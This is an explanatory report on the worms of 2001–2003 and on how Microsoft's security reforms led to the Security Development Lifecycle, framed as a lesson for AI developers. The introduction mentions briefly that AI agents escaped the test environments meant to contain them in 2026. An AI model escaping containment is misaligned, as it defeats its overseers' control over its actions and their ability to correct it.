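# How Microsoft Reformed Its Security After the Worms of 2001–2003, and What That Suggests About AI Developers

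## What were Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, and why did they spread so fast?

Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Blaster were computer worms that spread through flaws in Microsoft software between July 2001 and August 2003. They defaced web pages, knocked out cash machines and clogged office networks, and in response Microsoft changed how it wrote, shipped and repaired its products. In 2026 AI developers were embarrassed too, when their agents (AI models that take actions with tools, over many steps) broke out of the test environments meant to hold them. Enough time has passed to see how the Microsoft case turned out, so it can help show whether a company in this position reforms out of embarrassment, under pressure from its buyers, or only under legal pressure.

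Reputational pressure is the damage a company suffers from looking incompetent or careless in public. Buyer pressure is the threat that customers, insurers or investors will leave, pay less or charge more. Legal pressure is an existing law, investigation, lawsuit or order, or a credible threat of one. A company can answer any of these with a press release, so we look for costly reform, meaning a change that delays a product, takes staff or computing power from other work, or lets someone stop a release.

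### Worms, vulnerabilities, patches and defaults

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone's help. To get into a machine, it needs a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the machine do things its owner did not allow. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all used the same kind of flaw, the buffer overrun. It occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for some input but doesn't check that the input fits. Input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can write the excess so that the computer runs it as instructions, without the owner clicking on anything.

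A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Microsoft announced its patches in security bulletins numbered by year, so MS03-026 is the 26th bulletin of 2003. A default is the setting a product has after installation if nobody changes it. Defaults matter here because if the installer turns on a web server, the server will run even on the machines of people who don't know they have one.

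### Code Red and Nimda, 2001

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye disclosed a buffer overrun in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server. The same day, Microsoft issued bulletin MS01-033, *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001). The flaw was in a component that handled search requests. The overrun happened before the component checked who had sent the request, so anyone who could reach the web server could take complete control of it, even if the search service was not running.

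The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. Each copy used a random-number generator to choose which addresses to attack, but every generator started from the same number, so all the copies worked through the same list and mostly found computers that earlier copies had already tried. A second version, almost identical but with a random starting number, began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours in *Code-Red*, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, and began flooding a White House web address with traffic. It started spreading again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses that day.

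The method behind these numbers also matters for Blaster. CAIDA, Moore, Shannon and claffy's research group in San Diego, monitored a large block of internet addresses that no computer used. No legitimate traffic goes there, so a machine that keeps trying to connect to them is almost certainly scanning for victims. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had made two such attempts on the port that web servers use. This count is a lower bound over one day, but over longer periods it is far too high because internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses. Between 2 and 16 August, the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active within any ten minutes.

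Code Red did little to its hosts beyond writing "Hacked by Chinese" on some web pages. Its traffic did more harm. Routers, switches, modems and printers that the worm could not infect crashed or rebooted when a copy reached them. The usual estimate of worldwide cleanup costs, $2.6 billion, comes from the firm Computer Economics and is less reliable than the host counts. It includes Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared on 4 August, used the same flaw and left a back door on each machine.

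Nimda followed on 18 September. *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), published by CERT/CC, the government-sponsored computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the ways it spread: e-mail, shared folders on office networks, infected web sites, an older hole in IIS, and the back doors left by Code Red II. According to SANS, a security training institute, the e-mail attachment ran on machines with an outdated Internet Explorer as soon as someone opened or previewed the message. Reports at the time said Nimda had infected more than one million computers, a much rougher estimate than CAIDA's counts.

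### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, through a small service that tells other computers which port, or numbered network entrance, a database is using. Microsoft had patched the flaw in this service on 24 July 2002 with bulletin MS02-039, *Buffer Overruns in SQL Server 2000 Resolution Service Could Enable Code Execution*. The worm started just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minutes. Code Red's infections had taken 37 minutes to double.

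Slammer spread faster than Code Red because of how each worm sent copies of itself. Code Red had to open a connection to each potential victim and wait for an answer or a time-out, so an infected machine managed only about 11 attempts a second. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its line would carry them, on average about 4,000 a second in the early phase. After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million packets a second across the internet, and from then on the congestion it caused slowed its spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

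Researchers monitoring Slammer recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and put the total at 75,000 or more. Their count is a minimum, because two programming mistakes in the worm's random-number generator meant that many copies never tried the addresses under observation. Journalists later wrote of hundreds of thousands of servers. By either figure, Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red but caused more trouble. It carried no destructive code, but its flood of packets cut off whole sites. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals.

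Many network operators blocked the worm's port within an hour, which relieved the congestion. By then the worm had already infected almost every susceptible machine, so no defence that relied on a person noticing the attack could have stopped it.

### Blaster, August 2003

Blaster exploited a flaw in the Windows Remote Procedure Call (RPC) service, which lets a program on one computer call functions in a program on another. The flaw affected desktop versions of Windows as well as servers, and anyone who could reach port 135 on a vulnerable machine could exploit it. Microsoft released a patch on 16 July 2003 with bulletin MS03-026, *Buffer Overrun In RPC Interface Could Allow Code Execution* (2003).

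Microsoft kept the technical details vague to slow attackers down, but this gained very little time. A researcher recalled in a piece published by Errata Security (2013) that his team worked out the details in an hour and had a working attack about three hours later, at which point they knew a worm was coming. Someone published a version of the attack code on a mailing list on 26 July. Blaster's creator copied it and released the worm on 11 August.

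Each computer infected with Blaster tried twenty neighbouring addresses at a time, broke into the vulnerable machines it found, and made them download a copy of the worm. The number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes in the first hours, much slower than Slammer but faster than Code Red. On Windows XP, the attack crashed the RPC service, which by default made the computer restart. Home users' machines rebooted repeatedly, leaving too little time to download the patch. Nineteen research universities later reported spending an average of $299,579 each on five weeks of cleanup.

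Estimates of Blaster's size differ by a factor of a hundred or more:

- CERT/CC believed during the outbreak that the worm had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Internet News' *Worm Blasts Windows Users Worldwide*.
- A monitor on 16 million unused addresses, the same technique that CAIDA used for Code Red, saw about 106,000 infected addresses in the busiest 24 hours.
- By April 2004 Microsoft had found the worm on more than 16 million computers that connected to its update service, and about 8 million of them had accepted the patch and the cleaning tool (HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004) relays these figures from CNET).
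- The journalist Rob Lemos, in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*, cites Microsoft data of about 10 million PCs in the first few months and more than 25 million after eighteen.

The low and high numbers measure different things. A monitor on unused addresses detects only the machines whose attempts to spread the worm reach it, and nearly 95 percent of the networks on the internet produced no visible Blaster traffic, for reasons nobody established. Microsoft checked the computers themselves over many months, so it also counted machines infected long after August. Its figures are the better guide to the total. Braverman's *Win32/Blaster*, written for Microsoft in 2005, claims that Blaster copied itself to more computers than any other malicious software in history. That may be right, but comparing Microsoft's 10 million with Code Red's 359,000 exaggerates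 the growth, because nobody counted Code Red infections by checking the computers themselves.

### The patches were there

| Worm | Bulletin | Patch available | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | MS01-033 | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 (fast version 19 July) | 24 (31) |
| Nimda | MS01-020 (e-mail flaw) | by 1 May 2001 | 18 September 2001 | at least 140 |
| Slammer | MS02-039 | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
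| Blaster | MS03-026 | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |

Moore, Shannon and claffy date the Code Red patch to 26 June, but Microsoft's bulletin is dated 18 June, as is the e-mail notice that Finley forwarded to a mailing list in *FW* (2001). MS01-020, the bulletin for the e-mail flaw that Nimda used, must date from 1 May or earlier, because Microsoft published the higher-numbered MS01-023, *Unchecked Buffer in ISAPI Extension Could Enable Compromise of IIS 5.0 Server* (2001), on that day. The patch for the web-server flaw that Nimda also used dated from 2000.

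Each of these worms attacked a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. David Litchfield, who discovered the Slammer flaw, estimated that administrators had patched fewer than one in ten SQL servers in the six months the patch had been available. The best data on what owners did come from Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested ten thousand of the originally infected machines, chosen at random. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only 1.5 percent a day, even though the worm was in the national news and its return on 1 August had been publicly predicted. After the worm returned, the share of patched machines rose from 32 to 64 percent. The networks with the most infected machines, up to two hundred at once, belonged to Microsoft.

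### What the victims had in common

Most of the victims were running a service that they did not need. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, and the search component came with it. The number of machines spreading Code Red rose sharply at eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Real web servers stay on overnight, so Moore and his co-authors suspected that these were office desktops whose users did not know they had a web server. Slammer could also infect the computers of people who had never chosen to install a database, because MSDE, a cut-down version of SQL Server, shipped inside other Microsoft products such as Visual Studio. Windows did need RPC, the service that Blaster attacked, but home computers did not need to accept RPC connections from the internet.

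Owners also had to find and install each patch themselves. For Slammer's flaw, an administrator had to install a separate fix first. Anyone who installed the two in the other order had to answer "no" when the installer offered to overwrite files, or lose the protection. To check the result, Microsoft told administrators to look up the version number of one file for every copy of the database. The Blaster patch was simpler, but the Windows Update site was unreachable for long periods as millions of people tried to get it, and Microsoft's checking tools were often unclear about which patches a machine had. Fisher (2003), in *Users Blast Microsoft Over Worm Response*, quotes Paul Schmehl, a security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, on the reasons administrators fell behind: "almost none of them fall into the category of laziness or incompetence." A Microsoft manager told Fisher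 that the best advice was still to install the patch when it came out. The Code Red survey supports Schmehl in part. By mid-August, 81 percent of the infected machines at American universities had the patch, against 56 percent in the .com domain and about 13 percent in China. Skill and language clearly made some difference, but the procedure was also badly designed if it failed for most of the people who had to follow it.

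Finally, the machines had no firewall, a program or device that blocks connections nobody inside has asked for. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but Microsoft shipped it switched off, as Bekker explains in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*. During the Blaster outbreak, the antivirus researcher Mikko Hypponen told the reporter Roberts that he expected more infections in the evening, as people came home from work and connected unprotected PCs. Six months before Slammer, Microsoft had advised most networks to block the port the worm used. A firewall would have helped less against Code Red, since a public web server has to accept connections from strangers, but it would have shielded the office desktops.

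### How Microsoft handled flaws before 2002

Microsoft had a Security Response Center by June 2001, when Scott Culp, a program manager there, explained the IIS flaw to the press (Redmond Channel Partner, *IIS Vulnerability Compromises NT4 W2K Systems*, 2001). Windows Update also existed, as a web site where consumers could download patches. Lemos writes that Microsoft had neither the Center nor a Windows Update service in 2001, which is wrong about the Center at least.

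When an outside researcher privately reported a flaw, Microsoft wrote a patch, published a bulletin that thanked the finder, and e-mailed the bulletin to subscribers. Each customer's administrator then had to read it, work out which download matched which version of Windows, install the patch, and check for a particular entry in the system's settings to confirm that it had installed. Microsoft released bulletins whenever they were ready, at least 56 of them in 2001, and continued this practice after that year. The Slammer patch came in one of five bulletins that Microsoft put out in a single night, and another reissued a Windows Media Player patch from which the company had accidentally left out a file, according to MCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Out 5 Security Bulletins Overnight* (2002).

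Microsoft was repairing flaws one at a time, after somebody else had found them. The analyst Michael Cherry (2001) pointed out in July 2001, just as Code Red was starting, that the search flaw was the second unchecked buffer in an IIS add-on within three months. In its security checklists, Microsoft told administrators to disconnect the search component from the web server, but Windows restored the connection whenever someone added or removed a system component. Microsoft acknowledged this in the bulletin and advised everyone to install the patch as well. Marc Maiffret of eEye, the firm that had reported the flaw, told Lemos that Microsoft was responsive but was still learning not to treat such reports as marketing problems.

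Customers bore most of the cost. At the end of bulletin MS01-033, Microsoft disclaimed all warranties and all liability for damages, including lost profits, even if someone had warned it that such damages were possible. Microsoft still bore some of the cost, because Nimda was hard to remove and led to more and longer support calls.

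## What did Microsoft change in 2002?

In January 2002 Microsoft launched Trustworthy Computing, a company-wide programme that put security ahead of features. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, after two that had achieved little.

### The initiatives of 2001

The Secure Windows Initiative was a small team meant to remove vulnerabilities from Microsoft's products before release. It had existed since early 2000, but Microsoft publicly launched it at the RSA security conference in April 2001, with a "declaration of war on hostile code" (Microsoft, 2001). The original plan was for two or three people to review all the code in Windows, find the security flaws and file them for others to fix. Steve Lipner, who took over the team in 2001, later called this plan "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's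 Steve Lipner*.

The team soon turned to training and advising the product groups instead. In a collection of memories that Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, team member Michael Howard recalled that this worked but "simply wasn't scalable". Programmers kept asking the same questions, so he and David LeBlanc wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to answer them. In July 2001, *Secure Windows Initiative to Tackle Security Vulnerabilities* (Cherry, 2001) argued that even if the team succeeded, gaps would remain in the tools that Microsoft gave administrators.

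The second initiative, the Strategic Technology Protection Program, addressed those gaps. Microsoft (2001) announced it on 3 October 2001, two weeks after Nimda. In the first phase, Get Secure, Microsoft offered free telephone support for virus problems and a kit containing existing patches and a tool that turned off unneeded parts of the IIS web server. In the second phase, Stay Secure, it promised to bundle patches, deliver them to businesses automatically, and lock down the next version of IIS by default.

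Customers were unimpressed. One told Fisher (2001), in *Aiming at Security*, that it was "too little, too late", and the head of the Windows division conceded that some of the material was not new. The new update tools that administrators wanted were at least six months away. However, Cherry (2001), in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*, noticed a change of attitude. Microsoft had previously seemed to argue that attackers hit it more often because it was a bigger target, and that it had no greater obligation to its customers than its competitors had to theirs, but it now accepted a special obligation.

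Neither initiative gave the security staff any power over the people who wrote the products. Christopher Budd, who joined the Security Response Center in April 2001, writes in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* that the Center belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server. Product groups resisted fixing flaws so often, he says, that the Center's staff kept a list of the usual excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue". Microsoft had used the Secure Windows Initiative's methods while writing Windows XP, but within weeks of XP's launch in autumn 2001, eEye, the firm that had found the Code Red flaw, reported a hole in XP that a worm could have used.

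### How the memo came about

The idea of stopping work to look for flaws came from one product group. In October 2001 the security team for .NET, Microsoft's new platform for writing and running programs, asked Howard to look at some flaws they had found. The flaws were worrying enough that the group paused development, trained everyone and searched for more. Lipner told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that between one and two thousand people took part, and that they worked only on security until they were comfortable releasing the product.

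In December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and left him a copy of the book. Gates e-mailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. A few days later, Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer, told Howard he had been working on a company-wide commitment to security, privacy, reliability and business practices. These became the four "pillars" of Trustworthy Computing.

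Gates sent his memo to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. He wrote that computing should be as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. His most quoted instruction was that whenever a new feature competed with a security fix, "we need to choose security". He also wanted products to be secure as installed, customers to get fixes automatically, and all developers to learn secure coding. Gates expressed commercial worries throughout the memo. He linked security to .NET, on which Microsoft was betting its future, and warned that people would not use the company's other work unless they trusted it.

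The memo is vague about almost everything else. It sets no deadline, budget or measure of success, and Gates did not say who would decide when a security problem threatened a release date. He listed three goals, availability, security and privacy, and Microsoft settled on Mundie's four only later. Cherry noted that the details were still to come. In eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002), Mundie said Microsoft would make progress over a period of years, but he rejected "bug counts or vulnerability reports or privacy breaches" as the measure. He was partly right, since a company that looks harder for flaws will find more of them, but this left outsiders with little to hold Microsoft to.

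The memo did help security staff win arguments inside the company. According to Budd, it removed the resistance the response centre had faced, and Lipner told Stevenson that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without Trustworthy Computing. Both men have a stake in how the story is told, but Lipner was speaking at the time, in September 2002, when the other product groups had only just finished their reviews.

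### The Windows security push

A security push is a period in which a product team stops writing features and instead looks for and fixes security flaws. Lipner's team planned the one for Windows in December 2001, before Gates's memo, and copied the .NET group's approach on a much larger scale. Senior managers had approved the plan by the time Gates wrote the memo, although Lipner remembered the approval as rather loose. He recalled that nobody had ever said yes or no, "and we're suddenly shutting down Windows".

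In the last week of January, about four people trained everyone who contributed to Windows. They filled a room for some 950 people ten times, with separate courses for developers, testers and program managers (who plan features). On 1 February everyone stopped ordinary work.

The teams began by writing a threat model for each component, which listed what an attacker might want from it, every way an outsider could reach it, what could go wrong at each of those points and whether anything would prevent it. A threat model of the search component that Code Red exploited would have had to record that the component processed requests from anyone on the internet before checking who had sent them. The teams used the models to decide what to examine first, based on how exposed a component was and how much damage a flaw could do. Gates credited this step with half of all the flaws found during the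 push in an e-mail to customers a year later (*Gates Memo*).

Developers then read through the code, helped by two programs that search for likely buffer overruns, while testers attacked the product. The sample code that came with Windows got the highest priority because outside programmers copied it into their own products, even though none of it runs as part of the system. A named developer had to sign off on every file as secure. Lipner explained in MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) that if someone later found a vulnerability, Microsoft could "go back and ask why".

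The teams also reduced the attack surface, meaning all the code and services that an outsider can reach and try to exploit. This part of the push is the easiest to check from outside because the results were visible in the next server version of Windows, Windows Server 2003 (first called Windows .NET Server). Microsoft (2003) lists more than 20 services that the company switched off by default or gave fewer privileges. Those switched off included IIS and the indexing service, the two parts that Code Red had needed. Microsoft removed Universal Plug and Play, a feature for finding other devices on a network, because servers didn't need it. It kept some old features that customers depended on but shipped them turned off.

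Microsoft made some changes to limit the damage from any flaws that remained. It recompiled the server with an option that usually makes a program stop when an attacker exploits a buffer overrun, instead of running the attacker's code. It also ran web applications under an account with limited rights, so that breaking into one would no longer give an attacker control of the whole machine.

The push was messy. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that his team was "one step ahead of the developers at every turn" and that its threat-modelling methods were "pretty awful". The push also tried to turn every developer into a penetration tester, someone who finds flaws by attacking the product. Lipner came to regard this as one of the biggest mistakes, because most developers are not good at it.

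The halt also lasted longer than planned. According to the first press reports, programmers would stop only for February. Lipner's dates run to the end of March, Gates gave 10 weeks, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, gave 10 to 12 weeks, during which work on updates to Windows XP and Windows 2000 also stopped. The figures probably differ because only some include the training and the first repairs. By the end of March the teams knew what they had to change, but making and testing the changes took many more months.

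Customers were already testing a beta version of the server when the push began. Microsoft postponed its release in March, according to a timeline in eWeek. In September, Lipner still expected it late that year, but Microsoft did not put it on general sale until 24 April 2003. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products held their own pushes between March and July 2002, each lasting one to two months.

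### How many people, and how much money?

Published counts of the people involved range from 7,000 to more than 11,000. The lowest figure was a forecast from a *New York Times* article published two days after the memo, before anyone had stopped work, and is repeated in a USENIX lecture slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. A TechSpective article based on interviews with the security team years later gives "nearly 10,000 developers".

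The best figure for how many people stopped work is about 8,500, which Microsoft gave at the time and both Lipner and Gates used. It includes testers and program managers as well as programmers. Mike Nash, the head of Microsoft's security business unit, told Singer (2003), in *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*, that the company had trained some 11,000 engineers. That number is higher because, as Gates noted, "several thousand engineers in other parts of the company" also received the training. Three months after Nash's statement, Microsoft's press office wrote that more than 11,000 *Windows* engineers had stopped work, but it seems to have confused them with the people who took the course.

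The reported costs differ for a similar reason. In July 2002 Lipner told a conference that the Windows push had taken 1,400 to 1,500 work years, and that a Microsoft finance executive had put the cost at about $100 million. The work years are consistent with 8,500 people working for two months, which comes to just over 1,400. But $100 million would then be only about $70,000 per engineer per year, including benefits and office space, so Lipner was probably right to call the estimate low. In January 2003 Gates gave the most precisely worded figure, which was more than $200 million for all of Microsoft's work on Windows security during 2002, with "significantly more" for other products. Nash spoke as if the $200 million had paid for the 10 weeks alone, and MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) reports that Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, used it for the Trustworthy Computing investment in Windows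 Server 2003.

By either measure, this reform was costly in the sense used here, because it took thousands of people off other work and delayed a major product. Neither 2001 initiative had done anything comparable.

### The sceptics, and Schneier's tests

Nobody outside the company could know this in January 2002, and many observers took the memo for publicity. The Register suggested that it might be "another PR smokescreen". Gates had cited a change to the Outlook e-mail program as a model of choosing security, and The Register replied that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make it. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst at the research firm IDC said that Microsoft had always patched individual programs rather than reconsider the design that left them open to attack. Users were generally more positive. The memo also came in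 a week when, according to eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*, an addressing error had kept customers from downloading a critical patch for five days.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert and long-standing critic of Microsoft, congratulated Gates, then proposed the standards for measuring progress that the memo lacked. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) sets seven tests, each with specific changes that outsiders could verify.

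| Test | Example of what Schneier asked for | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data and code apart | No macros (small programs) stored inside Office documents | Hardly met: Office XP, already on sale, had macros off by default but still kept them in documents |
| Minimal defaults | Install only the features most users need | Largely met in Windows Server 2003 |
| Separate services | Let customers install file sharing without the services bundled with it | Little sign of it in Windows Server 2003 |
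| Resilient software | Run server programs without full administrator rights; no automatic updates until they are safe | Met on rights; Microsoft pressed on with automatic updates |
| Transparency | Better configuration tools; abandon the Registry, Windows's central store of settings | New tools, but the Registry stayed |
| Early publication | Publish new protocols a year before using them | Not met |
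| Work with outsiders | Reward independent researchers; let an independent body evaluate the flaws they find | Rewards from 2011; no independent body |

Microsoft did best on default settings, which it could change without giving up control of its designs. It moved slowly, or not at all, on Schneier's proposals to let outsiders see its designs or judge its flaws. It first invited outside researchers to address its executives and engineers in 2005, and began paying them in 2011. Schneier said he did not expect Microsoft to publish the Windows source code.

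Schneier's advice on automatic updates contradicted Gates's memo. Schneier worried that faulty patches would break machines and that attackers could hijack the update system, while Gates wanted fixes to reach customers without any effort. Both had good reasons in January 2002, but the Slammer worm greatly strengthened Gates's case a year later.

Microsoft's first year under the new programme looked quiet. No worm on the scale of Code Red appeared. Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, up from 60 in 2001 but fewer than the 100 of 2000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). The push can explain little of this quiet, because most of the software it had improved was not yet on sale.

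### Slammer, a year after the memo

On Thursday 23 January 2003 Gates e-mailed Microsoft's customers to report on the year's progress. He asked them to keep up with patches and use antivirus software and firewalls. Microsoft announced a new buffer overrun in its current servers the same day, and the Slammer worm began spreading that Saturday.

Few administrators had installed the six-month-old patch for the flaw that Slammer used. A security push could not solve that problem, because it improves code that a company is about to release, and Slammer attacked copies that people were already running, some of them inside other products. The SQL Server team had held its own push in 2002. Lipner and Howard (2005) explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the results went into Service Pack 3, a bundle of repairs for the existing product. Like the patch, the service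 pack protected only the customers who installed it.

Slammer also cast doubt on how thorough the team's review had been. Lemos writes that Microsoft suspended work on the next version of SQL Server and had the whole team review the code again, going back as far as SQL Server 2000. The company probably would not have ordered a second review less than a year after the first if it had trusted the results.

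Lipner told TechSpective that Slammer convinced him that Microsoft had to overhaul everything, including products already in use, and that security was "a business that we'd have to be in forever". The worm may have prompted him to act on an idea he mostly had already. Four months before it, he had told Stevenson that the Windows push came too late in the product's development, and that for the next version his team would do the threat modelling sooner, while the design could still change. Lipner and Howard later made the same criticism of all the early pushes, which they said had squeezed work that belonged at every stage of development into a few weeks and disrupted the teams' schedules. Matt Thomlinson, then a Windows developer, complained to his managers that the process was not automated, consistent or repeatable. Microsoft would therefore have needed another emergency push for each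 new product.

After Slammer, Lipner proposed a permanent programme to Mundie and to Scott Charney, whom Microsoft had hired in April 2002 as chief security strategist. Lipner's team turned the notes and techniques from the pushes into a list of requirements for every product group. When he presented the plan to the company's leaders in 2004, Ballmer approved it before the allotted time was up and told them they were "not going to discuss it anymore".

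## How does the Security Development Lifecycle work?

The programme that Ballmer approved became the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps that a product team must complete from initial planning to release. Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company launched it in July 2004. He presented the method at a security conference that December, and he and Michael Howard published an updated description in March 2005.

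Microsoft's teams already worked in phases, from deciding what a product should do to supporting it after release. Lipner and Howard kept these phases and required each team to write new documents and pass new checks. They also kept the security push, which had been an emergency measure in 2002, as one step among many.

### Requirements and design

At the start of a new version, the product team asks the central security team for an advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The advisor reviews the team's plans, tells it which security milestones it must meet, and stays with the project until release. The team writes its security goals into its planning documents. Nobody can fail at this stage, but the advisor tells the product's managers whether the security work is on track, so that they don't first learn of problems just before release. In later versions of the SDL, the team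 also had to set a "bug bar", a written standard for judging which security flaws it must fix before release. Microsoft's *Appendix O*, a sample security plan, puts this step at the very beginning of a project, before anyone is under deadline pressure to lower the standard.

In the design phase, the team describes the product's overall structure and identifies the parts its security depends on. It lists the attack surface and writes a threat model for each component. It can also set stricter conditions for release. For example, the team behind a heavily attacked product might ship the new version only after a period in which outsiders reported no flaws that the team hadn't already removed. Howard writes in *How Do They Do It?* that the design phase is not complete until the threat model exists.

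### A threat model for a small service

A threat model starts with a diagram that shows where data enters a program, which parts handle it and where it ends up. The team then goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong at each point. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues) uses a checklist for this called STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

Suppose a team is writing a service that collects fault reports on an office network. Any computer can send it a short message, which the service stores in a file. Administrators can log in to read or delete the messages. The diagram would show two entry points, one open to strangers and the other only to administrators, and the model might look like this:

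| Kind of threat | What could go wrong | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | Someone sends reports in another computer's name | Make each computer prove its identity |
| Tampering | Someone alters the stored reports | Let only the service and administrators write to the file |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | An administrator deletes a report and denies it | Keep a record of deletions |
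| Information disclosure | A stranger reads other people's reports | Check the reader's identity before sending anything |
| Denial of service | A stranger floods the service until the disk is full | Limit the size and number of reports |
| Elevation of privilege | An overlong report overruns a buffer and runs as instructions | Check the length, and run the service with few rights |

The team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do. The threat in the last row is the most serious here, because Code Red, Slammer and Blaster exploited the same kind of flaw. Howard's *Attack Surface* discusses a program with the same two entrances and predicts that attackers will choose the anonymous one, since anyone who can use the other is already an administrator. The team should therefore review the code that reads strangers' messages first and test it hardest. The team should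 also ask whether strangers need to send messages at all. If only office computers report faults, the service can ignore everything from outside the local network, which shuts out most attackers even if the code is flawed.

Lipner and Howard report that the security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. They concede that counts of flaws understate its value, because the flaws a good design prevents are never counted. This may be true, but it makes the team's view hard to check. The method was still changing years later. In a 2008 talk, Shostack said that Microsoft had developed more than one threat-modelling process a year. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, also observes that people used "threat" for both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong. Microsoft still teaches the STRIDE checklist, but its *Perform secure design review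 and threat modeling* warns that the checklist is no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

### Reducing the attack surface

Howard argues that developers should reduce the attack surface, the code strangers can reach, so that attackers have fewer flaws to use. Any code may contain a vulnerability, even if it looks perfect today, because attackers keep inventing new methods. As a rule of thumb, he recommends turning off any feature that fewer than 80 percent of customers use and making it easy to turn back on. Microsoft applied this rule to the POSIX subsystem, an old and little-used part of Windows, by removing it from Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. When Microsoft announced a vulnerability in POSIX in 2004, owners of those two systems didn't need the patch.

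If a feature has to stay on, the team can limit who can reach it by accepting connections only from the local network or by making users log in first. It can also run the feature with fewer rights, so an attacker who breaks in gains less.

These changes can break other things. When Microsoft restricted Internet Explorer in Windows Server 2003, Windows Update stopped working. Howard therefore wants teams to define the attack surface early and then count its parts every week, including open ports, running services and user accounts. In his example, a month of work closes one port but opens another, and adds a service and a user account with administrator rights. The team must explain or reverse each increase. Howard expects engineers who know about the count to avoid adding to it.

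### Implementation: writing and testing the code

During implementation, the team must follow coding rules, run automatic tools and have trained developers review the code.

Some of the rules forbid particular functions, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers call for routine jobs. In the C programming language, the function strcpy copies text until it reaches the marker at the end. It doesn't check whether the destination has enough room, so a long text overruns the buffer. Its replacement makes the programmer give the size of the destination, though replacements like this still depend on that size being right. Howard lists more than 30 functions that Microsoft banned from new code and wanted to remove from old code over time.

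Static analysis tools look for errors in source code without running it. Microsoft had used PREfix and PREfast the longest. Such tools can't determine on their own that a number in a function is supposed to be the length of a particular buffer, so Microsoft developed a notation for programmers to specify this. Teams had to fix the security problems that PREfast reported. However, Howard admits in *Trustworthy Computing* that many such tools produce so many warnings that it is hard to tell which are real. When a flaw reached customers, his colleagues checked whether the tool had missed it, ranked it too low, or reported it correctly to a person who dismissed it.

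Fuzz testing means feeding a program damaged input to see whether it fails. A tester takes a valid file or message and swaps some bytes at random, makes a number negative or far too large, or removes the marker at the end of a text. The makers of the fault-report service would send it many malformed reports and investigate every crash. Fuzzing often finds errors that static analysis misses, but someone has to build or adjust the tool for every file format and network protocol, and no number of tests can guarantee finding every error.

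Teams had to compile C and C++ code with /GS, a compiler option that helps protect against buffer overruns and that Microsoft had used on Windows Server 2003. The option can protect against a flaw even if nobody has found it.

### Verification, release and support

Once the product has all its features and customers are testing a beta version, the team holds a security push. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this timing began as an accident, because Microsoft's products happened to be at that stage in early 2002. Microsoft kept the timing because a late review covers the finished product, including old code that nobody had changed. The team assigns every file a priority and a named reviewer, and the push cannot end until reviewers have covered all the top-priority code. Howard later concluded that the age of code was the best predictor of vulnerabilities, better than its length or complexity.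 Programmers had less training when they wrote the old code, and they wrote it against different threats.

Before release, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) sums up the review's purpose as answering the question "Are we there yet?" The team had earlier tried the review on Windows Server 2003, which led to changes in the default settings that Microsoft shipped.

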